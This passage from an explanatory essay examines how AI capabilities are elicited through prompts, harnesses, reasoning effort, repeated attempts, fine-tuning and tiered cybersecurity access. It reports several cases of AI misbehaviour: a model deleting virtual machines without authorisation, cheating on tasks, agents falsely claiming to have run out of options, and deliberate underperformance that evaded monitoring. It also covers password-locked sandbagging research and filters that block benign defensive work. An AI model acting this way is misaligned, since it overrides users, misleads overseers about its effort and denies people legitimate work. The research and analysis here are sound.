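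The group split performance into efficiency, which is how much the agent's results improve for each unit it spends, and propensity, which is how much of the budget it spends before stopping. An agent that learns a lot from every score but stops after a tenth of the budget has high efficiency and low propensity. It needs different help from an agent that spends everything on uninformative tests. With larger budgets, the agents spent more units in total but a smaller share of the budget.

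The group first changed the prompt, telling the agent that the task was learnable, that a nearly perfect prompt existed, and that a score of around 4 was far below the best. With 1,000 units available, this statement alone raised the final score of an agent running GPT-5.5 from 0.133 to 0.412 on a normalised scale. For Opus 4.6, the group mostly used a longer version that added advice on running controlled comparisons and looking for new hypotheses. With 10,000 units available, the agent given this version finished with a higher score and used fewer units than before, but about 1.3 times as many tokens.

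This wording helped more than the generic encouragement that proved useless in the Wharton tests, probably because it included the fact that a very good solution existed. The group knew this, but someone with a real problem often doesn't. An agent given the same assurance about an impossible task could waste the whole budget.

The group then tried four changes to the control loop, with these results when the agent had 10,000 units:

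- In the "work harder" loop, the harness saved each submission and told the agent to keep improving it. In 13 of 15 runs, the agent's later messages claimed that it had reached a plateau or exhausted its options. It went on replying but stopped spending units, with more than half the budget left on average.
- The submission gate told the agent that the final evaluation would open only after it had spent 95% of the budget. The agent spent the units, but partly by testing old prompts again in very large batches, so the extra spending bought little improvement.
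- The handoff ended the run at each submission and started a fresh agent with the saved prompt, a summary from the previous agent and all the earlier results.
- Aggressive compaction summarised the history every 40,000 tokens.

The handoff and compaction produced the highest scores. The handoff and the longer prompt together roughly doubled the score at every budget and improved it for each of the five judges.

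Demanding more work therefore helped less than clearing the context. After a long record of failed attempts, the most likely continuation may be another failure or a statement that nothing is left to try. A fresh run starts with the findings but not the whole transcript. The fault in the ARC-AGI-3 harness, by contrast, was that it discarded the findings too.

Resetting the context also helped at smaller budgets, where the agents already spent nearly everything. With 1,000 units, the group used five fresh agents and told each that it had only 200. This version and compaction each used roughly 2.4 times as many tokens as the prompt change alone. The score improved at about the same rate per token as before, so these agents did better largely because they worked longer on each result. More elaborate ideas failed, including a manager that divided the budget among sub-agents and a long instruction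 about what it means to really try.

This study comes from one group and covers one kind of task. The group presents it as proof that such effects exist, not as an estimate of their usual size. The agent and the judge were also the same model, which may have made the judge's preferences easier for the agent to infer.

### Reasoning effort

A user can change how long a model runs within a single step by adjusting the reasoning effort setting. The names and number of levels differ between products. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks models, GPT-5.6 added a "max" level, at which Sol produced about 15,000 output tokens per task on the company's general index. The user normally pays for those tokens and waits for them.

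More reasoning lets the model try an approach, find an error and start again before answering. The benefit depends on how much trial and error the task needs. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 53.6 at its best, 13.1 points above Claude Fable 5. At medium effort it was still 11.4 points ahead, so the extra effort raised its score by only 1.7 points.

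The effect of reasoning effort also depends on the harness. Raising Astra's effort from low to maximum added 45 points on ARC-AGI-3 in the Standard harness, but in the Provider Adapter harness, scores across all effort settings varied by just over 3 points. A model needs less reasoning when it has kept its plans than when it has to reconstruct them at each move. However, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low effort in the Standard harness. Its maximum setting had the lowest total cost in both harnesses, perhaps because better moves finished the games in fewer steps.

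A single score does not show how performance varies with context, tools and running time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the release, shows performance at different levels of effort. For some of its computer security tests, it plots success against the number of tokens produced, in one case under both a two-hour and a six-hour limit. A curve that is still rising at its right-hand end suggests that a user with more time would get more from the model, while a flat one suggests that more effort of the same kind would add little, although a different harness might still help. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound, because longer runs, other scaffolding or fine-tuning could reveal further capability.

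More effort can also make results worse. In one of OpenAI's tests, each agent had five hours and one graphics processor to improve a small language model by training it. At higher effort, agents sometimes focused too narrowly on the evaluation they could see, which hurt their final results.

Persistence also has side effects. In a simulation of coding work inside OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol took serious actions that users had not authorised more often than its predecessor, though still rarely. OpenAI suspects this is partly because Sol is more persistent at the highest effort settings, which OpenAI staff use widely. The effects were also stronger under system prompts that emphasised persistence. In one case from real internal use, a user had approved the deletion of three virtual machines. When Sol could not find them, it ran the clean-up on three others without asking. Persistence can also make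 a measurement less reliable. METR detected so much cheating by Sol on its software tasks that it did not consider the resulting time horizon robust.

### Repeated attempts

Instead of making one attempt longer, a user can make several. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

The term (1 − p)^k is the probability that all k attempts fail. If a model succeeds on one attempt in ten (p = 0.1) and the user makes ten attempts (k = 10), this is 0.9^10, or about 0.35, so the chance of at least one success is about 65%. To reach 95%, the user would need 29 attempts.

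The formula applies to one problem at a time, so applying it to an average success rate across many problems can mislead. Suppose a model succeeds 20% of the time on half the problems in a test and never on the other half. Its average success rate is 10%, but ten attempts at each problem will solve only about 45% of them, because more attempts don't help with the half it never solves. Attempts can also depend on each other. If a harness passes notes from one attempt to the next, wrong ideas can carry over along with useful ones.

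The larger difficulty is finding the right answer among the ten. If the user picks one at random, the chance of success is still 10%. Taking the most common answer helps only when the correct answer comes up more often than any single wrong one. To get the full benefit, the user needs a check that is easier than solving the problem, such as tests for a program or a proof checker for a theorem. The treasurer can check whether the totals balance, but no similar test exists for the best wording of a condolence letter.

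An imperfect check also limits the benefit of repeated attempts. Suppose the check accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones, and the user takes the first answer it accepts. If each attempt has a probability p = 0.1 of being correct, the chance that the accepted answer is correct is 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05), or about 69%. More attempts raise the chance that the check accepts an answer, but nearly a third of accepted answers are still wrong.

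How capable a model looks can depend on how many attempts it gets. OpenAI's system card includes tests by Irregular, a security company, on eleven long simulated cyber operations. GPT-5.6 Sol solved seven of the eleven challenges, or 64%, but its average success rate was 28%. The 64% is closer to what someone could achieve with several tries and a way to tell when one has worked, while the 28% is closer to what someone should expect from a single try. If a user needs every attempt to succeed, even a model with a 90% success rate will get ten out of ten right only 35% of the time.

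### Open problems on a fixed budget

Mathematical proofs can be checked unusually reliably, even when nobody knows the answer in advance. Adamczewski, of the research organisation Epoch AI, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom built a benchmark from 68 conjectures that Paul Erdős posed or popularised and that were still open in August 2026. Bloom chose them for their interest and difficulty. The agent has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for proofs. A separate program accepts a submission only if it proves exactly the stated conjecture, uses only permitted axioms and passes Lean's own checks.

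Each of five models had one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, and the other four models solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom then made further, less systematic attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different agent configurations. Across all attempts, Astra solved five conjectures at a total cost of over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run.

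| Problem | Result | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The two conjectures from the benchmark run were solved on every attempt, so luck played little part in those results. All four successes on the other three problems cost more than $300, so repeating the original test with the same spending limit would not have produced them. The larger budget for each attempt mattered at least as much as the number of attempts. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) keeps Astra's official score at 3% because the extra attempts followed no fixed protocol.

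Most of the additional money went to attempts that failed. Astra completed 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures without solving any. If its average chance of success had been as high as 2%, and the attempts were independent, the probability of all 172 failing would have been only about 3%. Further attempts of the same kind would therefore be a poor investment for most of these problems, though this result is little evidence of how a different harness or a much larger budget would perform.

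Even the fixed budget was hard to enforce. Astra had no published price at the time, so the harness used the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was about half the real one. Attempts that reached the $300 limit had actually cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the costs and removed a disproof of problem 1 that had cost $405, which reduced the score from three to two. They could not correct for the effect of the wrong balance on the agent. When it had spent $300, its budget tool still showed about $140 remaining, and the correct figure might have changed how it worked.

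A model may also find a correct argument but fail the strict check because it cannot write the argument in Lean, particularly if the argument relies on results that Lean's library lacks. For an earlier Erdős problem that an OpenAI model had solved, the ordinary proof took 18 pages and the Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code. The benchmark therefore measures skill in Lean as well as in mathematics, and may substantially understate the mathematical skill.

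Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October 2026, many of them in a release of more than 700 proofs by OpenAI. Failure at $300 was therefore weak evidence about how long a problem would stay open. The solutions do not show what Astra could have done with a better configuration, because other models, human mathematicians and undisclosed amounts of computing may have contributed.

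## Changing the weights or the safeguards, and who is allowed to

Better wording, fuller context and a better harness don't change the model's weights. They may fail to bring out an ability that training has made the model very unlikely to show or that a safeguard blocks. The user then has to retrain the model or get access to a less restricted version, and developers often limit who can do either.

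### What fine-tuning can reach

Unlike a prompt, which changes only the input to a model's calculation, fine-tuning changes the calculation itself. In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies requests and the answers the model should give. For each fragment of an answer, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make that fragment more probable given the text before it. In reinforcement learning, the trainer only needs a way to score the model's own answers, and the program makes high-scoring answers more probable.

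Changing a model's weights or safeguards can produce behavior that instructions often can't. A museum with 20,000 catalogue entries in a house style that nobody has written down couldn't fit them all in a prompt, but it could fine-tune a model on them. Fine-tuning can also weaken tendencies from earlier training, including refusals, and a long enough run can teach the model something new.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting and possessing a capability. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so, and a prompt is reasonable as long as it doesn't supply the ability itself. Telling a model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting in a French–English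 dictionary is not. Gwern's rule lacks this restriction, so it would have counted what the dictionary supplied as the model's own ability.

The definition deliberately excludes any capability that only fine-tuning would reveal, so someone with the weights may get more from a model than it "possesses" in this sense. Fine-tuning can also teach new skills, so a better score afterwards doesn't prove that the model already had the skill. The amount of training data helps to determine whether it did. If a model writes good programs after fine-tuning on four examples, it must have had most of the skill already, just as a handful of sentence pairs can't have taught GPT-3 French.

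### Skills hidden behind a password

Evaluators rarely know everything a model can do, so they can't tell whether an elicitation method has found all of it. Greenblatt and colleagues got around this by training a model to hide its skills unless a request contained a password. In the training examples, answers to requests with the password came from a strong model, and answers to requests without it came from a much weaker one. The trained model did well with the password and badly without it. Its score with the password gave the researchers a known ceiling, which they then tried to reach without the password.

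The main experiments covered four tasks: writing code, solving competition mathematics, answering multiple-choice questions and explaining the fault in a piece of code. The locked models had about seven billion weights. On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. The multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries much less information than a whole program. The model stayed well below its ceiling only on explaining faults.

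Demonstrations in one subject also unlocked others, even when the researchers had locked each subject with a different password. An evaluator may therefore not need demonstrations of the exact skill being tested. But training on subjects that were not part of the locking was less effective.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When they came from Llama-7B, a weaker model, the locked model did better than Llama-7B but often remained far below its own full ability. This is a problem for testing the most capable models, because if a model does a task better than any available expert, nobody may be able to provide good enough demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous knowledge by fine-tuning it on answers from an earlier Claude, and they think this weakens the conclusions that can be drawn from the test.

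Reinforcement learning doesn't need demonstrations, but the model has to succeed occasionally before there is anything to reinforce. In one method, the model attempted 640 problems in each round and the researchers trained it on the best 64 answers. If it had a one in a thousand chance of solving each problem, more than half of such rounds would contain no correct answer. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden skill at writing code and explaining faults when the locked model's visible performance was good enough to start from. It worked less well on mathematics when the locked model was imitating a very weak one.

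Greenblatt and colleagues did not specifically design their password locks to resist clever prompting, and they warned that their models were poorly suited to testing how well prompting works. *The Elicitation Game*, a paper at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), compared prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering, which changes the network's internal signals while it runs but not its weights. It also used models that showed a skill only when given a password, including a variant hardened against elicitation. Only fine-tuning recovered the hardened model's hidden coding skill. An evaluator who couldn't fine-tune that model would have recorded the skill as absent.

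### From built locks to ordinary models

These experiments show that a model can score badly on a task while still having the skill, but they can't show how often this happens in models that nobody has locked. Greenblatt and colleagues built their own cases partly because they knew of only a few natural ones, such as a finding that some models gave worse answers to users who said they were uneducated.

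Their results may also make fine-tuning look more reliable than it is. A password lock can be a very simple rule, whereas ordinary models may withhold a skill for reasons that depend on context in more complicated ways. The researchers had also strengthened most of the skills before hiding them, which may have made the skills easier to recover. In a toy experiment on very small models, those locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked afterwards, though the total was still small. The hardened variant in *The Elicitation Game* may instead make prompting look less useful than it would be on an unhardened model.

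Whether a model would hide a skill without being built to is a separate question. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring inside the company found no deliberate underperformance. The two results concern different models, but the first makes the second less reassuring, because monitoring that finds no underperformance may have missed it.

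Even when fine-tuning works, it doesn't show what a model could do with better tools or a better harness, so the evaluator still has to configure the software around the model.

### Safeguards as part of the default

Developers have deliberately blocked much of what a default user can't get a model to do, using trained refusals, filters or both. In Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released to the public in September 2026, a small detector reads the network's internal signals on all traffic and picks out anything that looks related to cybersecurity. A second language model then helps decide whether to block the conversation. On most interfaces, a flagged request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so a person who asks Fable 5.1 a security question may be testing Opus 4.8 instead.

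This kind of substitution drew complaints when Fable 5, the previous version, came out in June. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a backlash from AI researchers over the rerouting of questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Users also objected to invisible safeguards on the development of frontier language models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic apologised and decided to make these safeguards visible. Invisible safeguards are a particular problem for measurement because a tester can't tell a restricted answer from the best the model can do.

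OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives approved security workers access to less restricted models. The first tier, Daybreak Blue, removes the outer filters from GPT-5.6 Sol without changing its weights. Daybreak Red provides models with further training in security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports the share of advanced cybersecurity requests that each version completed in an internal test, which helps separate the effects of filters from those of trained refusals.

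| Version | What differs from the default | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, default | Nothing | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | Outer filters removed | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | An earlier model trained for security work | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | Sol with further training | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference to these requests, because the model refused them anyway. This doesn't mean that the filters are weak, since OpenAI acknowledges that they can block legitimate defensive work that Sol would otherwise do.

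The jump to 95% mostly measures willingness. OpenAI's skill tests gave mixed results. On one benchmark, GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than Sol at turning known software flaws into working exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw). Sol did better on a harder benchmark under the standard limit. It also did better on a test of finding flaws and reporting them, where the Cyber model sometimes wrote shorter and less detailed reports. An evaluator who had tested only default Sol would have learned very little about its skill because of its refusals.

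### One model, several defaults

In September, Anthropic released the same weights under two names. Fable 5.1 is for everyone, and Mythos 5.1 has more permissive safeguards for vetted users. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Astra under one name but varies what different users can do with it.

| Version | Who can use it | Treatment of security work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | The public | Blocks exploit development and sends most flagged requests to Opus 4.8 |
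| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Vetted people and organisations | Relaxed safeguards, for life sciences at launch and for cybersecurity later |
| Claude Security | Anthropic's enterprise customers | Uses Mythos 5.1 to scan code and suggest patches, which people review |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard | The public | Restricts the most advanced security work |
| GPT-6 Astra, higher-risk accounts | Users whom OpenAI has flagged | Refuses a broader range of requests |
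| GPT-6 Astra, advanced security access | A small group of testers, with Daybreak Blue to follow | Allows more advanced security work |

Anthropic divided security requests into four classes for Fable 5. Prohibited uses, such as making ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual use includes exploit development and penetration testing, in which a security worker tries to break into a system to find its weaknesses. Low-risk dual use includes finding flaws that other tools can already find, and benign use includes debugging and installing patches. Fable 5's filters were meant to block the first two classes. As a "safety margin", they also blocked requests that didn't look clearly safe, including many low-risk requests and some benign ones.

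Fable 5.1 keeps the same general boundary but lets anyone search source code for flaws. It still blocks searching compiled programs for flaws, because attackers are more likely to have only the compiled version. Anthropic expects fewer mistaken blocks than at Fable 5's launch, though more than with Claude Opus 5.

This makes "the model's score" ambiguous. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 could turn known crashes in Firefox 147 into exploits. With safeguards off, it produced a full exploit in 245 of 250 attempts (98%). The test used the browser's JavaScript engine without the sandbox and other defences of a real browser, so this is not the success rate against an ordinary Firefox user. Anthropic gives no separate score for Fable 5.1, because its filters fired consistently across the security tests and left its performance nearly identical to that of Opus 4.8. Anthropic tested the unrestricted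 version because it shows what the weights can do and what an approved user would get. Better prompting or a better harness within the permitted uses would not close the gap between Fable 5.1 and the unrestricted version.

OpenAI made a similar choice for Astra, the first model it has rated Critical for cybersecurity. The rating means that a model, given suitable tools and access, could discover new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) states that its exploit-development results reflect Daybreak Blue access, not the default product. Astra got a perfect score on one exploit-development benchmark, but a member of the public could not expect the same help from the default product.

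The public default isn't the same for everyone either. OpenAI has trained Astra to refuse more when an account is flagged as a possible risk, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes stricter limits on several topics for users OpenAI knows or predicts to be under 18. This slightly resembles a password lock, since the same model responds differently depending on the information it is given about the user. But a user can tell from a refusal that something is being withheld, whereas a password-locked model just gives a worse answer. A tester using one ordinary account would see only one of these defaults.

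### Who should get the less restricted version

The main argument for tiered access is that defenders need many of the same skills as attackers. A penetration tester has to break into a system to show its owner how someone else could. Whether the work is legitimate depends on who is doing it and with whose permission, and a model can't verify either from the text of a request. Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it can't verify. Checking identities before granting access bases the decision on at least some evidence.

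Restricting everybody would also hinder defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many of them have met high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two unknown flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, and reported them to Google, which fixed the vulnerability. OpenAI also quotes a customer who says the model took less than a day to finish work that earlier models had failed at, on and off, for weeks. That quote is a testimonial in a product announcement, and Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI sees defensive security as a critical source of revenue, so the repaired flaw is stronger evidence that the access can help people outside the programme.

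One objection is that vetting will make mistakes. Suppose 10,000 people apply, ten of them attackers and the rest defenders, and the checks catch 90% of the attackers but wrongly reject 5% of the defenders. The checks then admit one attacker and turn away about 500 defenders. Stricter checks may keep out the last attacker but will probably reject more defenders. An approved person can also lose control of their account.

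OpenAI replies that approval is only one of several controls. It also uses monitoring, limits on approved use and legal attestations, and since 1 September 2026 it has required individual Daybreak accounts to adopt hardware security keys. These measures could limit the damage from a mistaken approval, though OpenAI gives no error rate for its vetting. The model itself could still act outside its instructions, which OpenAI acknowledges is a danger of running models with reduced safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* makes a related criticism, that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework governs how capable a model is but not who gets to use it. A model's capability rating can trigger safeguards, but it doesn't determine how good the vetting has to be.

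Access is also unequal, because large companies and well-known security firms are easier to vet than a volunteer who maintains a widely used program or a small hospital with one technician. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 was initially limited to certain organisations in the United States. Companies have differed on how widely to open access. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders*, OpenAI offered an earlier security model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to thousands of verified defenders just after Anthropic had restricted a more powerful model to 11 organisations.

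The case for starting small is that defenders can repair important software before the same skill becomes common. When Google repairs Chrome, people who update their browser benefit whether or not they could have used the model. That does little for the hospital's custom software. Claude Security helps somewhat, because customers can have their code scanned and receive suggested patches without direct access to Mythos 5.1, but the hospital would still have to be an enterprise customer.

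Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run it without the provider's filters or monitoring, and the developer can't take the copies back. The copies keep their trained refusals, but Greenblatt and colleagues cite several studies in which small amounts of fine-tuning undid safety training. Vetting therefore has little effect on someone who can retrain a comparable open-weight model themselves.

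The reply is that vetting still matters while the restricted model can do things that the available ones can't. Anthropic's rules use this comparison. They aim to block Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models would miss, and they treat flaws those models can already find as lower risk. Its method for rating ways around safeguards works similarly. For example, a model that could have found Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, before it became public in December 2021 would have helped an attacker a great deal. Finding it today is no help, because every scanner detects it. Restricting a skill therefore becomes less useful as open models acquire it, and may eventually inconvenience defenders more than attackers.

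Open weights also let outside researchers test a model by retraining it, as Greenblatt and colleagues did in their password experiments. Researchers who can reach a model only through its provider's interface need the provider's cooperation to run the same kind of test.

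## Who goes beyond the defaults, and how expert techniques become defaults

Few people will retrain a model or apply for restricted access. Anyone with an ordinary subscription can write better instructions, attach files or raise the reasoning effort, but many subscribers rarely do. The best-known figures on this come from OpenAI, which can observe how people use ChatGPT and has a commercial interest in people using it more.

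### The capability overhang

OpenAI published three pieces on the capability overhang within four days in January 2026, and each describes a different gap. *AI for self empowerment* (OpenAI, 2026) defines the overhang as the gap between what AI systems can do and the value people get from them. *Ending the Capability Overhang* (OpenAI, 2026) compares what the tools can do with how typical users use them. *How countries can end the capability overhang* (Osborne, 2026) describes a gap between those who take advantage of the tools and everybody else. George Osborne, a former British chancellor, runs OpenAI's programme for governments.

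The main figures only compare users with one another, by the number of reasoning tokens they used. A model generates these tokens before it answers. Among subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, which costs $20 a month, a user at the 95th percentile used 7 times as many reasoning tokens as the median subscriber, and almost 3 times as many per message. OpenAI's average employee used 15 times as many as the median subscriber, and more than 5 times as many per message.

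OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) reports that among active paying users of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, 19% had never used data analysis, 14% had never used reasoning and 12% had never used search. It also reports that workers at the 95th percentile sent 6 times as many messages as the median worker.

### What a sevenfold gap in tokens means

Part of the gap comes from the heavy Plus user sending more messages, perhaps a little over twice as many as the median user (7 divided by 3). This estimate is rough because the heaviest users overall may not be the ones with the most tokens per message.

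The threefold difference per message doesn't show that heavy users get better answers either. Tokens measure how much work the model does, not the quality of the result. A tax lawyer's questions may take more tokens to answer than a request for a recipe, even if she uses the product without configuring it. Good configuration can also reduce token use, as it did when OpenAI changed the harness settings for ARC-AGI-3.

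The counts also don't show whether the user or the software chose the amount of reasoning. OpenAI limited the comparison to Plus because its subscribers have automatic access to reasoning models and tools. The software may therefore apply more reasoning whenever a question looks difficult, and a heavy user may never have opened a settings menu.

Another problem with the figure of 15 is that it compares an average with a median. A few very heavy users raise an average but not a median. If nine of ten colleagues use 1 unit each and the tenth uses 51, the average is 6 and the median is 1.

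OpenAI acknowledges that its measure is an imperfect proxy and that choosing Plus subscribers introduces some selection bias. Leaving out the more expensive Pro plan removes many of the most advanced users, which probably makes the gap look smaller, while leaving out free users removes many of the lightest users and has the opposite effect. The selection also complicates the comparison of countries. Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest average use of reasoning, but a $20 subscription costs a larger share of income there, so subscribers may be unusually committed users.

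OpenAI equates 7 times the reasoning with 7 times the computing power and claims that AI's usefulness "will scale directly with compute power". OpenAI has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells access to computing. The token counts can't test the claim because they don't measure results.

The figures for features that people had never used avoid some of these problems, but the 86% who had used reasoning include anyone who tried it even once. Some of the other 14% may not have had the option, since administrators can control which models their organisation's members use, according to an OpenAI help page.

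### When the software makes the choice

Before August 2025, ChatGPT users who wanted a reasoning model had to pick one from a menu. With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced a router, software that sends some requests to a fast model and others to a reasoning model. On 10 August, shortly after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman posted that the share of users using reasoning models each day had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, took this as a sign of how few people had used the menu to upgrade from GPT-4o.

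Besides adding the router, OpenAI was raising the limits on how much reasoning people could use (Dataconomy, 2025), and a new model attracts people who want to try it. The figures don't separate people who chose reasoning from those whose requests the router sent there. Still, the share of free users using reasoning probably wouldn't have risen at least sevenfold so quickly if they had all had to find the setting themselves.

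OpenAI later reversed part of this change. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* describes a release note of 11 December 2025 announcing the end of automatic switching for free users and subscribers to the cheaper Go plan, whose default became GPT-5.2 Instant. Gizmodo attributes the decision to cost, while The Decoder points to users' impatience with reasoning models, which can take several minutes to answer. OpenAI had already added a button to cut the wait short. The Decoder argued that the company should have taught people when waiting was worthwhile.

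With GPT-5.6, the default for free and Go users became Luna, the smallest model in the family, and they couldn't select Sol. The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* criticised this arrangement, and OpenAI replied that Luna was better than the previous free default. Free users did have a better model than before, but they had no access to OpenAI's frontier reasoning models, so part of the gap for them was now due to price rather than skill.

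### Whether people learn with experience

If people learned to configure models through practice, the gap might close without any change to the defaults. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users, using conversations from one week in February. The longer-standing users had a success rate about 5 percentage points higher. The difference was about 3 points among people doing the same narrowly defined task, and about 4 after also controlling for model, type of use and country.

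Claude itself judged whether each conversation had succeeded. The comparison also leaves out people who signed up early and then gave up, and early users may have been more skilled from the start. Anthropic raises both problems, but its controls can't remove them.

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) addressed this in *Adopt ≠ Adapt* by following about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over time. The users first appeared in the data between April and September 2024, and the sample deliberately included many heavy users. Heavy users completed more tasks and brought more complex work, but they already differed from light users early on. Individual users' task completion rose by only 0–2%, and the complexity of their messages, measured by sentence length, rose by 6–10%. Compared with these individual changes, changes in the whole population were about three times as large, because newcomers behaved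 differently from earlier users, and differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large.

The completion measure is weak. In a test sample, two people agreed on only 62% of the labels, and many conversations labelled incomplete had no concrete task. In one, the user only wrote "Hi". About half or more of the conversations in 2024 were simple factual lookups, which leave little room for technique. The study is still better suited than Anthropic's to detecting learning, and it suggests that much of the difference Anthropic found comes from who signed up early and stayed.

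OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports larger changes. Six months after signing up, users sent 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The count of task kinds is cumulative, so it can't fall, even if someone tries a kind of task once and never returns to it. Neither figure measures whether people got better results.

What studies find about user behavior within a conversation depends heavily on what they count. *The AI Fluency Index* (Anthropic, 2026) examined 9,830 conversations from one week in January. Users refined earlier output in 85.7% of them, but told Claude how they wanted it to interact with them in only 30%. However, the sample included only conversations with several exchanges. It left out people who took the first answer and left, so the 85.7% can't be used to estimate how common default use is.

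In *Informal learning emerges in everyday human–LLM interaction*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) applied a much stricter measure to 128,569 public conversations about coding and writing. Users elaborated, tested, revised or extended ideas in 4.9% of the 491,685 user turns. Even if each of those turns came from a different conversation, fewer than 19% of the conversations would contain one. The measure was meant to detect signs of learning, so it may miss users who give complete instructions at the start. Some of the data comes from WildChat, where Hicke and Tomlinson found that expert users are heavily overrepresented, so the rate among ordinary users may be lower.

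Knowledge of the subject may matter more than time spent with the product. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Claude read each transcript and rated how well the user understood the task. An accountant who had never programmed could count as an expert if she knew exactly which rules her script had to enforce. Novices achieved verified success, meaning success backed by evidence such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher.

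Both ratings came from a model reading the same transcript, which may exaggerate the link. A user who states precise requirements looks more expert, and if she also confirms that the result meets them, the session is more likely to count as a verified success. But the comparison controlled for the kind of work and its estimated value, so experts don't appear to have done better just by choosing easier tasks.

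### How techniques become defaults

Since individual habits change slowly, an expert technique may reach more people if a developer builds it into the product than if everyone has to learn it. For example, developers used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers to train reasoning models that work step by step without being prompted to. People who use these models benefit whether or not they have heard of step-by-step prompting.

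Control loops became part of the software around the model. Claude Code and Codex include one, so the programmer with the bill splitter no longer has to build her own harness. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* describes "goals and loops" that keep an agent working until it finishes a task, much like the loops researchers built for the poem experiments.

People can also package a working configuration and share it. In OpenAI's products, a skill is a set of reusable instructions, and a plugin can combine skills with connections to a company's data and tools. A sales plugin, for example, might contain the team's playbook and give the agent access to customer records. The plugin's author has to understand the work, but colleagues only have to install it. On a smaller scale, OpenAI describes a Dutch doctor who built custom versions of ChatGPT that use national guidelines to draft replies to patients.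 She checks each draft and estimates that this saves a third of her time, though her estimate comes from promotional material.

These routes differ in how widely they spread a technique and how easily a provider can undo the change. A trained habit comes with every copy of the model, while a provider can withdraw a software feature, as OpenAI did with its router for free users. Shared configurations help only the people who install them, and their instructions may go out of date when the work changes.

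A default also can't supply what only the user knows. Ethan Mollick, who worked on the Wharton prompting tests, describes in his newsletter One Useful Thing how he gave GPT-6 Astra his forthcoming book and asked for a trailer. Without clear instructions, the model used Blender, a complex 3D animation program he hadn't known it could operate, and delivered a film in 45 minutes. Mollick made no production decisions, but he rejected a joke and later asked for a more cinematic version. He argues that people get more from these models when they contribute their own knowledge and taste and are willing to experiment. The book he was promoting makes the same argument, though it fits Anthropic's finding about subject expertise.

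### Why the gap can close and reopen

Putting a technique into the default can remove the expert's advantage on one task while the same advantage appears on a harder one. A simple model shows how. Let a be the model's ability and d the difficulty of the task, and suppose the chance of success is

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − d))

In this hypothetical example, configured use always adds 2 to a model's ability, a. An older model has an ability of 0 in default use and a newer one has 4. The easy task has a difficulty of 0 and the hard task has 6.

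| Task and model | Default use | Configured use | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task, older model | 50% | 88% | 38 points |
| Easy task, newer model | 98% | 99.8% | 2 points |
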